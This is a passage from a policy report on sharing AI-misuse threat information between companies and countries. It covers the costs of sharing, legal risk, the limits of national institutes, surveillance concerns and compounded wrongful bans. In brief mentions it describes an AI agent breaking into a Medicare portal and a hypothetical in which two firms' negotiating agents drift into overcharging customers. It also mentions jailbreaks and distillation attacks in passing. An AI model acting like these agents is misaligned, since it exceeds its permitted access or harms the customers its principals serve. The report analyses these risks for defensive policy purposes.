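The American government's Automated Indicator Sharing system is closer to an automated federation, because computers exchange the signals directly. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators shared through the system fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, mainly because one major contributor stopped sending data. The 2015 law protected participants throughout that period, so legal protection was not enough to sustain sharing in this case, though it may be necessary.

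### Costs for the company that shares

An exchange can benefit its members as a group even when each company loses by contributing. Suppose six developers belong to an exchange. Preparing a warning takes the sender 3 units of staff time and legal review, and the warning is worth 1 unit to each of the other five. A company that shares alone loses 3 units. If all six share one warning each, every company gains 5 units from the others' warnings and spends 3 on its own, for a net gain of 2.

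Competition can turn this gain into a loss. Suppose half of what a rival gains comes at the sender's expense, perhaps because the rival's product becomes safer and wins customers. Each sender then loses another 2.5 units, so each of the six ends up 0.5 units worse off. If a standard form and clear legal rules lowered the cost of a warning from 3 units to 2, each would end up 0.5 units ahead.

A company would still do best by receiving warnings and sending none. The exchange could prevent this by cutting off members that don't contribute, but that would exclude small agent businesses with little to report. They need warnings too, and an intruder may choose them because their monitoring is weak.

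Competitors also learn from the content of a warning. If a company reports that 5,000 accounts extracted its model's hidden reasoning, competitors learn that the model's safeguards failed and may find it easier to copy the method. If the report explains how investigators found the accounts, a careless or dishonest member could pass that on to the people who ran them.

A company that shares information may also get into trouble with the government. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that giving Gold Eagle details of weaknesses could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the trigger a narrow jailbreak. Other AI developers might now hesitate to report jailbreaks of their own models.

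The Frontier Model Forum tries to reduce this fear by keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. In its slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warns against designing exchanges that accidentally trigger a duty to report. The separation may encourage companies to be more open with each other, but it also means a regulator could be the last to hear of a serious incident.

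### Agents that cross company boundaries

These exchanges depend on an investigator at one company noticing something and telling another company. When AI agents from different businesses deal with each other, there may be nothing for either business to notice. Suppose a shop's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate prices, and over thousands of negotiations they settle into a pattern that overcharges customers. Each business's log looks normal because its own agent followed its instructions. Only a comparison of results across many shops and suppliers would show the problem.

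In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort such systems by how much authority the organisations share.

| Arrangement | Who can act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation can inspect and stop the whole system |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Each controls its own agents and depends on the agreement for the rest |
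| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority; action depends on public infrastructure and voluntary cooperation |

A federated detector fits the second arrangement best, because the common rules could require every business to keep comparable logs and label each transaction with a shared number. In the third arrangement, a business may not know who runs the agent it is dealing with, or even that it is an agent. Reid and colleagues therefore list standards for identifying agents among the things still missing. Their report analyzes possible failures and controls but does not test them, so it does not show how often such failures happen or how many a shared detector would catch.

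None of the exchanges described above appears to fill this gap. The Frontier Model Forum shares information about models and attackers, and Gold Eagle shares information about software flaws. A harmful pattern between two honest companies' agents involves no attacker and no flaw in any single program.

### Why a worldwide exchange is harder

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. A worldwide exchange would have to decide whether to admit the Chinese developers that two of those members accuse of copying their models. The accused companies could use membership to learn which of their accounts other members had found, but the exchange would lose evidence that nobody else has if it excluded them. In the relay to Claude, Moonshot's records would show which real customer was behind each request, while Anthropic saw only the fraudulent accounts.

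The American bill treats China as a source of the threat, and its definition of a protected partner, taken from the 2015 law, excludes foreign governments. China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). An American exemption would not protect companies under European competition law. Meserole has asked for guidance on export controls as well as antitrust.

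National AI institutes could pass warnings between countries, so a company would need to trust only its own country's institute. In 2024, the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, formed a network of these institutes, which has mainly worked on testing models. China is not a member. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, the American institute could have alerted its Australian counterpart as soon as OpenAI reported the breach. But the institutes don't hold companies' logs, so they could pass on only what companies chose or were required to tell them.

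Even an exchange that included every country would miss models that people run on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without an account or a payment to the developer, and no provider would have a log of the prompts. The victim of an attack would still see strange log-ins, and a cloud host might notice heavy use if the model ran on its machines.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. A federation of model providers might therefore have only that long to detect misuse of a new capability before actors can switch to an open model. After that, it would mainly catch actors who still preferred the providers' models because they were better or more convenient.

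### The argument over shared monitoring

Advocates of sharing point out that attackers already combine several companies' services, while defenders look at one company's records at a time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security. Some of its authors work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations. Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the American bill, argues that legal protection would remove companies' excuse for staying silent about threats.

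Critics can accept all this and still object to the resulting system. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. A network built to find weapons makers could also find protesters or migrants, and a government would only have to change what the detector looks for. Sharing models or fingerprints instead of conversations would not prevent this misuse, because the purpose of the system is to pick out people by what they ask and do.

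Mistakes would also do more harm. Suppose six developers each wrongly ban 0.1% of honest users, independently of one another. Today, an honest user with accounts at all six can switch to another company if one bans them. If every ban applied at all six, about 6,000 in a million of these users would lose all their accounts. Requiring two companies to reach the same conclusion independently would lower this to about 15 in a million, but real errors are not independent. A security researcher who looks like an attacker to one company will probably look like one to the others.

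Getting a mistake corrected can be hard even at a single company. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. In a shared system, he might have had to persuade several companies, some of which would never have seen the original evidence.

Government fusion centres give critics further grounds for doubt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States set up dozens of these centres to combine local and national information about terrorism. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft reports the centres had produced over about a year. It found that officials had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect civil liberties. It found no report that had uncovered a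 terrorist threat.

Lantern shows that sharing can work better than this when members agree on the harm and investigate each signal themselves. The American bill requires companies to have "reasonable internal controls" on how they use what they receive, but it does not require them to publish error rates, submit to an outside audit, or tell a banned user that the evidence came from another company.
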